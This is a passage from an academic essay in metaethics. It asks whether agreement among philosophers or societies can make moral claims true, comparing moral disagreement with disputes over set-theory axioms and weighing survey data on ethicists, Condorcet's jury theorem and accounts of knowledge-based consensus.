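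This seems the right way to test whether an axiom is self-evident, but it leaves out why so many mathematicians have no opinion. They can prove theorems for a whole career without deciding whether the axiom of choice is true, while few people could get through a year without deciding whether some lie was justified. In the comments on *Rosenberg on intractable moral disagreement*, Leiter's discussion of an essay by Alex Rosenberg, Rosenberg pointed to another difference. Mathematicians agree on a great many less basic results, he said, such as the answers to calculations, but it is hard to think of many interesting moral claims with similar support. Gideon Rosen added that the continuum hypothesis is hardly disputed. Set theorists agree that it is an open question, and no school of mathematicians simply asserts it and uses it as a premise. Clarke-Doane conceded this about the continuum hypothesis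 but not about axioms such as choice and replacement.

In an earlier blog exchange with Clarke-Doane, Leiter (2009) observed that set theorists seem to have settled many basic questions since the 1870s, and asked whether moral philosophers had settled any about right action since the 1670s. Clarke-Doane replied that mathematicians mostly agree on which theory to work in, which isn't the same as agreeing on which is true. A mathematician might think a rival to ZFC more likely to be true and still use ZFC because it is more intuitive. Set theorists have also learned a great deal about which claims follow from which axioms. If philosophers wrote out every ethical theory formally and worked out all its consequences, they would make the same kind of progress without learning which theory was true. Leiter also suggested that moral philosophers are quick to accuse one another of corruption. Clarke-Doane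 answered that arguments on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics had often become so hostile that subscribers needed reminders about etiquette.

Clarke-Doane's reply helps moral realists because it suggests that a subject can contain facts even if its experts disagree about the axioms. But it doesn't support the consensus argument, because if mathematicians with a view on the axioms are as divided as moral philosophers, agreement that the axioms are true can't be what makes mathematical claims true.

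### Does disagreement mean that someone is wrong?

Clarke-Doane's *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) quotes a comparison that G. E. Moore made in 1903. Nobody would be surprised if a man who thought that 5 + 7 = 25 added 5, 7 and 9 and got 34. Moore thought that people go wrong in ethics in the same way, but are much harder to persuade of their mistake.

David Enoch has used arithmetic to defend moral realism, in an argument that Jonas sets out in *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (2019). When two people disagree about arithmetic, we assume that at least one of them is mistaken, because most of us already believe that there are arithmetical facts. Moral realists may therefore assume the same about moral disagreements. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), Enoch also points out that if the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, it follows only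 that no truth about slavery has always been universally accepted.

So moral disagreement is compatible with moral facts. Leiter can accept this, because he argued only that the absence of moral facts better explains the disagreement. Two friends who get different totals for a restaurant bill can add it up again, and one of them will soon find the mistake. But Kantians and utilitarians have checked each other's arguments for two centuries without finding a mistake that both sides recognise. A realist still has to explain what kind of mistake could survive so much checking.

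### Many set theories, one patient

Jonas's own objection is that a realist about mathematics doesn't have to assume that anyone is mistaken. In Euclid's geometry, if a point isn't on a line, exactly one line through the point never meets the first line. In other geometries there are many such lines, or none. Each geometry is true of its own kind of points and lines, so mathematicians no longer argue about which one is true, unless they are asking about physical space.

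Pluralists such as Hamkins take the same view of sets. The philosopher Mark Balaguer goes further and holds that every logically possible mathematical object exists. Since these objects take up no space, none can displace another. If pluralism is right, set theorists who seem to disagree about an axiom may just prefer to study different sets.

A set theorist can add either the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, so are both of the resulting theories, and a pluralist thinks that each is true of some universe of sets. The set theorist can publish results in both theories without choosing between them.

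Suppose that a healthy person signs a statement refusing all blood transfusions, and is later left unconscious by a car crash and will die without blood. A moral theory that gives priority to people's own choices implies that the doctor must withhold the transfusion, while one that gives priority to saving life implies that the doctor must perform it. Both theories may be consistent, and the doctor can study both, but can act on only one of them in treating this patient. The doctor can't leave the question open either, because waiting amounts to withholding the blood.

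Jonas uses the example of whether to execute people who murder for pleasure. A pluralist might say that execution is right in one "moral universe" and wrong in another. If a moral universe consists of a culture's values, this is relativism. If it consists of facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, Jonas says, a realist must hold that only one such universe is correct. Jonas adds that people use moral language to decide how to act and to cooperate, which they couldn't do with conflicting answers.

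The last point shows that moral pluralism would be inconvenient, not that it is false. A moral pluralist would also deny that only one universe is correct. The transfusion case supports Jonas better, because the need for a single answer comes from the situation rather than from a definition of realism.

Some set theorists reject pluralism and still look for the one true universe of sets. Jonas replies that pluralism only has to be a coherent option to show that realists needn't assume anyone is mistaken. It is less clear whether pluralism would also make mathematicians reliable. Clarke-Doane has argued that if pluralism is true, mathematicians who had grown up believing different consistent axioms would still have had true beliefs, but about different sets. Smith, in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*, objects that an expert who denies the axiom of choice may insist on talking about the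 same sets as its supporters. That expert would then believe something false, even if other sets exist for which the denial is true.

Jonas doesn't extend pluralism to statements about the ordinary whole numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Mathematicians have a definite structure in mind when they make these statements, so someone who gets a sum wrong is mistaken about it. A moral realist could therefore say that ethics is like arithmetic rather than set theory. Jonas comes close to saying this when he compares the actual world, in which we have to act, to the structure that arithmetic describes. If ethics is like arithmetic, Enoch is right to assume that someone has made a mistake. But experts rarely disagree about arithmetic for long, so it is a poor example of a subject with facts its experts never agree on.

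### Knowing what is right and deciding what to do

Clarke-Doane came to agree that ethics and mathematics differ over pluralism, but he doesn't think moral facts explain the difference. In *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*, he imagines a philosopher who convinces us that every consistent ethical theory is true. Besides goodness and obligation, there would be "shgoodness" and "shobligation", and further properties for every other consistent theory. The doctor might learn that withholding the blood is obligatory and that giving it is shobligatory. Learning that two rival set theories were both true would end the dispute between them, but the doctor would know both facts and still have to decide whether to give the blood.

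Clarke-Doane develops this into the New Open Question Argument in his book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020). Moore had argued that we can know everything else about a thing and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane argues that we can know what we ought to do and still wonder whether to do it, since we may know that we "shought" to do something else.

He concludes that realism and objectivity, which philosophers usually treat as going together, are in tension. He calls a question objective if it allows only one answer. He is a realist about mathematics, but thinks that its basic questions outside arithmetic can have several equally good answers. The question of what to do allows only one answer, because a person can do only one thing, but no fact determines that answer. In his view, people decide what to do rather than discover it.

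Sharon Berry doubts that the question stays open. In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Berry suggests that people who understand the word "ought" can't sincerely conclude that they ought to do something without intending to do it, unless they are weak-willed or conflicted. If the doctor hears about shobligation and starts to hesitate, the doctor is reconsidering what they ought to do, not choosing between "ought" and "shought". Berry also asks why taking a stand on a practical question should commit anyone to thinking it is objective.

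Berry's first objection may be right about the word "ought", but it leaves moral facts with a smaller role than a realist would like. If nobody can accept an "ought" claim without forming an intention, then that intention helps settle what the doctor will do, and Clarke-Doane could agree with that.

Sarah McGrath raised other objections, which Clarke-Doane (2024) answers in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. She points out that some facts do seem to settle questions of this kind, as when knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that we can't derive what we ought to expect from what will happen, any more than we can derive other "oughts" from plain facts. This is hard to believe, because someone who knows that it will rain tomorrow and asks whether to expect rain seems confused.

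McGrath also suggests that "ought" might have no rivals such as "shought". Clarke-Doane answers that we could still ask whether to be guided by moral facts at all. To decide whether to save a drowning child, you need to know that the child is drowning and that you can help, but not that helping would be good. He thinks you should help even if it weren't. McGrath replies that the purpose of moral theories might be to explain why certain things are the things to do, not to guide decisions. Clarke-Doane thinks this would make ethics no more practical than sociology.

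Someone who sees a child drowning doesn't need moral theory, but the doctor is in a different position. The doctor knows that the patient refused blood and will die without it. It is still unclear how much each fact matters, and that seems to be a moral question.

### What follows for premise 3

Premise 3 of the consensus argument is that what suffices for truth in mathematics suffices for truth in ethics. But mathematics may have support that ethics lacks. Gilbert Harman noted in 1977 that physicists rely on mathematics to explain what they observe and never seem to need moral principles. Paul Horwich has argued, in reply to Clarke-Doane's book, that this is why mathematical beliefs are easier to justify than moral ones. Clarke-Doane objects that being useful in an explanation isn't enough to justify a belief, and Field's attempt to do physics without numbers suggests that science may not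 need mathematical objects. Even if science supports mathematics, it does so because mathematics helps explain observations, not because mathematicians agree.

The comparison helps moral realists defend their view. If people can know facts about sets without observing them, and despite disagreement about the axioms, it is hard to reject moral facts just because we can't observe them or agree about them. But the comparison doesn't give realists a reason to believe that there are any moral facts. And if pluralism about sets is true, realists can't cite set theory as a subject in which one side of a lasting dispute must be wrong.

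Error theorists can reject both mathematical and moral facts by adopting Field's view of mathematics. They can also accept mathematical facts and reject moral ones for Mackie's reason, which is that moral facts, unlike mathematical ones, would have to give everyone reasons to act. Clarke-Doane's comparison is a problem mainly for people who believe in mathematical facts but reject moral ones on the ground that we couldn't know about them.

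Constructivists look for moral truth in the standpoint of people who have to act, so they may welcome the idea that practical questions need a single answer even if no independent facts supply one. But they still need to show that good reasoning would lead the doctor to one answer and not the other. The comparison with mathematics doesn't help them show this, because good reasoning from different axioms leads to different theorems.

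The comparison with mathematics helps defenders of consensus least. If there is one true universe of sets, mathematical truth depends on what that universe contains. If pluralism is right, any consistent axioms describe real sets, even if only one set theorist accepts them. By that standard, a slave society's moral code would be true if it were consistent, and so would a lone abolitionist's. Defenders of consensus who want only the shared code to be true have to give agreement a role in ethics that it doesn't have in mathematics.

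Clarke-Doane's later argument gives defenders of consensus a reply to Foot's earlier objection. Her comparison with etiquette suggested that agreed standards can't settle what a person who rejects them should do. If Clarke-Doane is right, facts that don't depend on agreement can't settle it either.

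## How far philosophers and societies agree in ethics

The doctor deciding whether to give blood to the unconscious patient could consult bioethicists, who study the ethics of medicine and medical research. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 824 American bioethicists. They agreed most strongly that clinicians must not give life-saving care to an adult who is able to make the decision and has refused it. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports a similar result from a separate survey of 200 researchers and journal editors, in which 95 per cent agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them.

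Most bioethicists seem to agree about the transfusion, but they could still disagree about moral theory. Premise 2 of the consensus argument requires agreement on axioms as well as verdicts.

### Two surveys of ethicists

Some sceptics argue that moral philosophers know little about right and wrong because equally able colleagues disagree with them. The philosopher Mark Boespflug ran two surveys for "The Scope of Moral Disagreement and the Conciliationist Case for Moral Skepticism" (2025) to find out whether the two sides in moral disputes are of similar size. He charts the answers on a web page, *ethics data*.

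Boespflug advertised an online survey on two philosophy blogs. Of the 409 people who answered, 364 had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, and about nine in ten of these worked in ethics or claimed competence in it. People who answer a blog post may not be typical, so Boespflug also ran a second survey of ethicists at a random sample of 10 American universities that award doctorates in philosophy and 18 American colleges. Of the 136 ethicists invited, 48 took part.

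The percentages below leave out people who were unsure, which makes some majorities look larger than they would otherwise.

| Claim | Share who agreed | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chattel slavery is wrong | 100% | Departments |
| Governments are justified in allowing same-sex marriage | 98% | Departments |
| Abortion should be legal in the first trimester | 91% | Online |
| Abortion should be legal in the second trimester | 82.5% | Online |
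| Abortion should be legal in the third trimester | 51% | Online |
| Virtue ethics is the best general moral theory | 44% | Departments |

All the ethicists in the departmental survey also condemned killing or imprisoning people for their religious beliefs, and making children do dangerous work. More than 97 per cent condemned foot binding, female circumcision and torture as a punishment. A sample of 48 people is too small for unanimity to show that nobody in the field disagrees. If 5 per cent of American ethicists defended slavery, a random sample of 48 would include none of them about one time in twelve.

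The ethicists agreed by large majorities even on questions that divide the public, which is more surprising than their rejection of slavery. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of Americans wanted stricter gun laws. An overwhelming majority of the ethicists wanted them too. Among online respondents who specialised in assisted dying or euthanasia and took a side, 78 per cent thought it morally permissible for a doctor to help a patient die. Most ethicists thought it wrong to eat meat from factory farms, though far fewer objected to meat from animals raised humanely.

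The surveys covered about 100 issues. The ethicists split nearly evenly on only a minority of them, including zoos, bringing back extinct species, cutting police budgets, and preferring job applicants because of their race or gender.

The ethicists were also divided over normative theory, the general account of what makes acts right. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, judge acts by their results. Deontologists, including Kantians, think some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Boespflug writes that the online respondents could hardly have been more evenly split.

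The answers about punishment show the same pattern within a single subject. Of the online respondents who claimed expertise in punishment and took a side, 85 per cent thought capital punishment should be illegal. But the respondents as a whole were fairly evenly divided over what mainly justifies punishment. Some philosophers say it is justified because it prevents crime, and others because criminals deserve it.

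### A liberal profession

The ethicists in both surveys were about ten times as likely to be liberal as conservative, and about 25 times as likely to be very liberal as very conservative. Perhaps they agree on guns and abortion because they share a political outlook and find arguments for it afterwards. Boespflug gives four replies to this objection.

One reply to the charge of groupthink is that an opinion can carry some weight even if it isn't independent of other people's. Another is that the charge comes suspiciously late. Philosophers used to complain that ethicists never agree on anything, and it would be odd to accuse them of groupthink as soon as a survey finds agreement. This second reply is a fair point about the debate, but it isn't evidence about how ethicists form their views.

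Boespflug's third reply is that if ethicists were prone to groupthink, they would presumably agree about normative theory too. Since they don't, many of them probably reach the same verdicts from different theories, which gives those verdicts some independence. But shared politics could also produce this pattern. Political pressure would push ethicists to agree about gun control but not about virtue ethics, because only gun control has a recognisably liberal position.

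The fourth reply relies on the conservatives in the sample. In the online survey, 80 per cent of them supported background checks for all gun sales, 55 per cent thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and 47 per cent thought capital punishment should be illegal. Boespflug concludes that being conservative doesn't predict an ethicist's position on most controversial issues.

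This conclusion is too strong. The figures show that conservative ethicists often depart from standard conservative positions, but we have to compare conservatives with everyone else to find out whether politics predicts people's answers. In the online survey, only 11 per cent of conservatives thought abortion should generally be legal in the first trimester, against 91 per cent of all respondents who took a side. The departmental survey is of little use here. Its percentages for conservatives are nearly all 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, which suggests that it included about four of them.

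Religion makes a similar difference among bioethicists. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 60.5 per cent of theists and 10 per cent of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible, as did 20.5 per cent of respondents overall. If the field were half theists and half atheists, and each group's views stayed the same, about 35 per cent would disagree. For voluntary euthanasia, 75 per cent of theists and 3.7 per cent of atheists disagreed that it is permissible.

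The size of a majority among philosophers depends partly on who enters the profession. This is a problem for the view that philosophers' agreement makes moral claims true, because on that view a few decades of different hiring could change whether euthanasia is permissible.

### Philosophers on theory and method

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, is the largest recent survey of what philosophers believe. It reports the views of 1,785 philosophers, fewer than a quarter of the 7,685 invited, on up to 100 questions from across philosophy. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and could choose more than one. On normative theory, 37 per cent chose virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism.

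These groups show little sign of converging. Bourget and Chalmers had asked the same question in 2009 and compared the answers from similar departments, counting only people who chose a single theory. Deontology fell from 25.9 to 22.5 per cent and consequentialism from 23.6 to 21.3, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2. No theory's share rose, though part of the fall may come from a survey change that made it easier to choose several answers.

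Some philosophers, called particularists, doubt that there are any moral axioms to agree on. They think that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, because a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. For example, the pleasure an act gives is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes torture worse. In the 2020 survey, 34 per cent of respondents favoured particularism and 55 per cent favoured the opposing view, generalism, so it is hard to say that philosophers agree on which principles ethics rests on.

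Premise 2 also refers to agreed standards of reasoning, and respondents agreed only slightly more about these. About half counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods, while 29 per cent rejected it. This disagreement matters for ethics because reflective equilibrium starts from particular claims that seem right. Even on logic, 54 per cent favoured classical logic and 26 per cent a non-classical one. Philosophers share many standards that a survey wouldn't ask about, such as avoiding contradictions and answering objections, but a Kantian and a utilitarian can both meet those standards and never agree.

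Bourget and Chalmers, like Boespflug, found large majorities on some practical questions. In their survey, 82 per cent thought abortion in the first trimester was permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment was impermissible. But 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat meat, and 45 per cent thought it wrong.

The respondents also disagreed about imaginary cases that philosophers use to distinguish between ethical theories. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one, and 63 per cent would switch it. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and 22 per cent would push him, while 56 per cent would not. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share who favoured switching varied by about 12 percentage points depending on which question they saw first. Philosophers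 therefore agree most where the main theories agree, and their answers can be unstable elsewhere.

Of the philosophers surveyed, 62 per cent favoured moral realism and 26 per cent opposed it. When a more detailed question offered several views, 21 per cent chose constructivism and 5 per cent error theory. These results give little support to the consensus argument. Even if agreement among philosophers settled philosophical questions, the view closest to a consensus is moral realism, which holds that moral truth doesn't depend on agreement.

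Most philosophers think that their training helps with moral problems. For *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. About 88 per cent thought that philosophers are better than other people at analysing moral problems, but only 49 per cent thought that they are also better at judging them. About 11 per cent thought they had neither advantage. Many philosophers therefore claim to be better at finding the structure of a moral argument without claiming to be more reliable about its conclusion, and an argument's structure doesn't determine which axioms to start from.

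### Rules that societies share

Premise 2 allows the agreement to come from a society instead. But Americans are divided over guns. Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion and less likely to accept paying organ donors. If either group's agreement can determine moral truth, we have to choose which group to use.

Societies might still agree on more basic rules. For "Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019), the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven such rules. The rules were to help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed resources fairly and respect other people's property. Curry's theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and it predicts that people everywhere will approve of all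 seven.

The researchers took passages about morality from anthropologists' accounts and coded whether people in each society regarded these kinds of behaviour as good or bad. Of the 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a Pacific island group, where people admired a man who stole openly, because doing so showed that he wasn't afraid of others. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

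A larger study in 2024, "Moral Universals", by Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry, added 196 societies. The researchers listed words connected with each rule and counted them in the texts by computer. They again found most of the rules in most societies, with small differences between regions and between societies that get food in different ways.

This is good evidence that moralities have something in common, but weaker evidence that they share agreed axioms. The coders recorded what an anthropologist reported about a society, not how many of its members agreed. They looked for seven rules chosen in advance, so they could have missed others, and a rule's absence from a text may mean only that the anthropologist didn't write about it. A word count is cruder still, because it can show that a text discusses bravery but not when people think bravery is required.

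The coding also doesn't show how people rank the rules or whom they apply them to. The Kwakiutl chief's warriors were loyal to his family and perhaps brave. Benedict's readers also value loyalty and courage, but they don't think either justifies killing nine sleeping people. A slave society could accept all seven rules, and slaveholders would benefit from teaching two of them, deferring to superiors and respecting property.

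Societies that share moral principles can still reach different verdicts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out. If one society accepts polygamy and another forbids it, both views might follow from the same basic principle applied to different circumstances. People also disagree about the death penalty partly because they disagree about its effects. To find out whether two societies differ in their basic principles, researchers have to rule out such explanations.

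Richard Brandt, who lived among the Hopi in Arizona in the 1950s, found that their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he couldn't trace to different beliefs about the facts. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett argued in 1996 that white Southerners in the United States are more willing than Northerners to accept violence in response to an insult. They traced this to settlers from herding communities, where a man with a reputation for retaliating was less likely to have his cattle stolen. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues reported in 2016 that small-scale societies differ in how much a person's intentions affect moral judgements of that person's actions.

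The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to show that differences like these would survive careful reflection. Southerners and Northerners might agree about insults if they tried to make all their moral beliefs consistent. But premise 2 is that people already agree, so a defender has to find agreement that exists now.

### A commission that agreed on cases

In 1972 American newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Two years later Congress set up an eleven-member commission to recommend rules for research on human beings and identify the ethical principles behind those rules. Albert Jonsen, a philosopher and former priest, was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for it as a consultant. They described its discussions in *The Abuse of Casuistry*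 (1988).

The commissioners included scientists, lawyers and ethicists, and among them were Catholics, Protestants, Jews and atheists. They usually agreed about what researchers should be allowed to do, as long as they discussed particular kinds of case, though Jonsen and Toulmin had expected constant disagreement. The commissioners compared difficult cases with easier ones, asking, for example, how the risks of a proposed study on children compared with the risks children ordinarily run. But they gave different and sometimes incompatible reasons for their conclusions. Jonsen and Toulmin inferred that people are often more certain about cases than about the principles that are supposed to support them.

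They had a theory to defend, since their book argues for casuistry, which means reasoning from case to case. The commissioners also had to produce recommendations, so some may have accepted a compromise they didn't think was right. One commissioner, the law professor David Louisell, dissented from part of the commission's report on research involving fetuses.

A more serious objection is that the commission did agree on principles. Its *Belmont Report* (1979) names three: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Researchers still use them. But they don't work like axioms, because they don't determine what to do when they conflict, or even what each requires on its own. The report considers whether prisoners should be allowed to volunteer for research. Respect for persons seems to require letting them choose, but it also seems to require protecting them,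 because prison conditions may pressure them to agree. Two commissioners could accept all three principles and still disagree about whether prisoners should be allowed to volunteer.

### From agreed verdicts to axioms

Different moral axioms can imply the same verdicts. This is a problem for a defender of the consensus argument, who might say that ethics can start from agreed verdicts and look for axioms that imply them, as Russell thought mathematicians do. *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (Baumann 2022) discusses philosophers who think that the main moral theories could agree about every particular act. For example, a deontologist thinks you must not tell a lie even to stop two other people from lying. A consequentialist can reach the same verdict for a different reason, by treating your own lie as a worse result, from your point of view, than the two lies you would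 prevent.

Something similar happens in mathematics. Geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines with the claim that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. They get the same theorems because, given his other axioms, the two versions are provably equivalent. Moral philosophers can't prove this about the theories they actually hold, which give different answers about the man on the footbridge. Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, so the choice of theory seems to affect verdicts.

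We could also count a moral claim as true if it follows from every theory that many philosophers accept. "Slavery is wrong" would probably be true, while "you must not push the man" would be neither true nor false. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it makes moral truth depend on which theories are popular enough to count. Also, if one of those theories is Harsanyi's, which tells people to maximise average well-being, it isn't true that slavery would be wrong in the imaginary society of 90 masters and 10 slaves.

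The defender could also give up on axioms and say that agreement on a verdict makes it true. Ethics would then have plenty of truths, at least while the agreement lasted. But mathematicians don't treat their results this way. When Heawood found the gap in Kempe's argument, they concluded that they had been wrong to accept it from the start.

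## When agreement is evidence of moral truth

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem for eleven years. During that time, it was sensible for an outsider to believe the theorem because mathematicians did, and the theorem turned out to be true. Agreement can be good evidence of a truth that it did not create. Whether moral agreement is ever such evidence depends on how people came to agree.

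Agreement supports a claim only if people are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. We can calculate how much support it gives with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. We multiply the initial odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the agreement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, the initial odds are 1 to 1. If people would agree on it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, the ratio is 4 and the odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. If people would agree on it 80 per cent of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and their agreement is not evidence for the claim.

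Slaveholders would probably have agreed that slavery was permissible whether or not it was, because they profited from it, so their agreement is almost worthless as evidence. If they had all agreed that slavery was wrong, that would have been much better evidence, since they had so much to lose by thinking so.

This condition is awkward to apply to basic moral claims. Most people who believe in moral truths think that torture for fun could not have been all right, so it is strange to ask what everyone would have believed if it had been. The same problem arises in mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. We can instead ask how often the way people reached their agreement leads to true conclusions rather than false ones. For example, a referee who misses half the gaps in the proofs he reads is a poor guide to which theorems are true, even though no true theorem could have been false.

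### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majorities. If 101 people judge independently whether some practice is wrong, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Adding more judges brings that figure closer to 100. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers the figure further.

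Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, notes that it is unclear when real people judge independently and are right more often than chance, or how anyone could tell. Prejudice can make a whole population do worse than a coin toss on a particular yes-or-no question, even when people think about it. In a society where nearly everyone grew up thinking slavery natural, each person's chance of judging it correctly may have been far below 50 per cent.

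Shared errors also make a group of judges equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. If each judgement has variance v, the average of n judgements has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent judgements has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the effective number of judges.

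Boespflug's online survey of ethicists had 364 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy. If their judgements correlated at r = 0.1, they would count as 364/37.3, or about 10 independent judges. If each had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right roughly three times in four, whereas a majority of 364 independent judges would almost always be right. Recruiting another thousand philosophers would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 10 at this correlation. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and r would be hard to measure for moral judgements because we would need to know which judgements are errors.

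Philosophers do not judge independently, because they read and answer one another's arguments. This exchange may still be worthwhile if it makes each of them more accurate. The majority of nine independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time is right 73 per cent of the time, so one person who is right 80 per cent of the time is a better guide. Miller reports that the evidence on group discussion is mixed. Habermas cites studies in which critical discussion leads people towards the truth, while Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon cite others in which it makes groups more extreme.

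People also shift their moral judgements without hearing any arguments. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 participants dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, for example by not telling a partner that they are millionaires. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of forum users had taken each side, while others did an unrelated task, and everyone judged the same dilemma again. Participants who saw the split changed sides or became less confident in 15.9 per cent of judgements, compared with 5.3 per cent for those who did the unrelated task. Seeing the split made other participants more confident.

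It can be reasonable for participants to take the forum's verdicts into account when they answer. But anyone who then adds their answers to the forum's counts some of the forum's opinions twice.

### When knowledge explains a consensus

It's usually sensible to believe what nearly all scientists agree on, even though they share training, journals and assumptions. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Boaz Miller argues that outsiders who cannot check a claim themselves may infer it from the experts' consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of that consensus. Outsiders therefore have to rule out luck, biases that mislead all the experts, and motives unconnected with truth.

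In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on the dangers of atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe levels. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Ethics committees also have reasons to appear united, so their members' separate opinions may be better evidence than a joint recommendation.

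Miller thinks that knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions together, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Social calibration: the experts use the same standards of evidence, the same formal methods and the same basic categories.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence all seem to support the agreed view.
3. Social diversity: people with different backgrounds and interests share the view.

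Ethicists are only partly calibrated. They all object to contradictions, but some give great weight to intuitions about particular cases and others give them little. Miller allows that experts can share standards without sharing deeper beliefs. For example, a group of eighteenth-century scientists all reasoned with the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, though some of them doubted that the fluid existed. Kantians and utilitarians differ more than these scientists did, because they disagree about which facts count in favour of an act. The caloric theory was also false, so calibration alone does not guarantee that what experts agree on is true.

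Ethics comes closest to consilience when different theories reach the same verdict. A utilitarian objects to the suffering that slavery causes, a Kantian to the treatment of people as property, and a contractarian to rules that slaves could never accept. This is weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments, because philosophers adjust their theories to fit verdicts they already hold. Milo, for instance, would change his description of the ideal contractors rather than let them permit torture. Factual evidence depends less on the theories. Aristotle's defence of slavery relied on a belief about what some people are fit for, and anyone who has seen what freed slaves and their descendants achieved has reason to reject that belief, whatever moral theory they favour.

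Miller illustrates the importance of diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause cancer. Several kinds of study support it, but tobacco companies paid for all of them, so it may well be false. Ethicists' agreement on gun control looks like rather weak evidence by this standard, since so few of them are conservative. Their agreement on slavery looks like much stronger evidence, because conservatives and liberals, believers and atheists, and the descendants of slaves and of slaveholders all share it.

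The philosopher Aviezer Tucker thinks agreement is evidence of knowledge mainly when the people who agree are diverse. On his account, knowledge is the best explanation when a large group agrees without coercion and its members share no interest or bias that could explain their agreement. Miller replies that people are subject to so many influences that they are bound to agree on some things by accident. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, and Miller thinks their agreement gives this view no extra credibility.

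This example may not refute Tucker, because orthodox religious leaders have more in common than their doctrines suggest. Most are men, and most belong to traditions that value large families. But for any moral view, it is hard to be sure that the people who share it have no common bias, and all humans may share some biases.

### No independent check on moral experts

We trust forecasters, engineers and doctors partly because we can check their results. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, raises a problem for the view that there are moral facts. We readily defer to experts in most subjects, but it seems wrong to believe that eating meat is permissible just because an ethicist says so. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, deferring to those people ought to be as normal as deferring to a geologist.

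The lack of an independent check would explain some of this reluctance. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, argues that even if one group were right about morality more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to find out which group. Without one, we don't know whether the probability in Condorcet's theorem is 60 per cent or 40. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation, comparing deference in ethics to deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than you to find the answer. Nobody thinks you should simply adopt a peer's opinion.

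We can partly check an ethicist's judgment by asking whether they have the facts right, avoid contradictions, and reach conclusions that other people accept after calmer thought, as in Enoch's story about Alon and the wars. These checks can expose some bad judges, but they can't distinguish between two well-informed and consistent ethicists who start from different principles, which is where an outsider most needs help.

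### Other explanations of moral agreement

Nearly everyone thinks that parents have special duties to their own children. Evolution can explain this without any moral facts, because ancestors who looked after their children left more descendants than those who didn't. There are similar explanations for loyalty to one's group and for returning favours, two of the rules that Curry and colleagues found in most of the societies they studied. The diversity of these societies doesn't rule out such explanations, since their members share an evolutionary history.

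Philosophers call such explanations debunking when they suggest that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) describes three main kinds, which explain moral beliefs by emotions, culture or natural selection. These combine easily because genes and culture both influence emotions. Evolution also gave people their eyesight, but a good explanation of why people believe a lion is nearby normally includes the lion. By contrast, the explanation of why people believe in parental duty does not seem to require that neglecting children is actually wrong.

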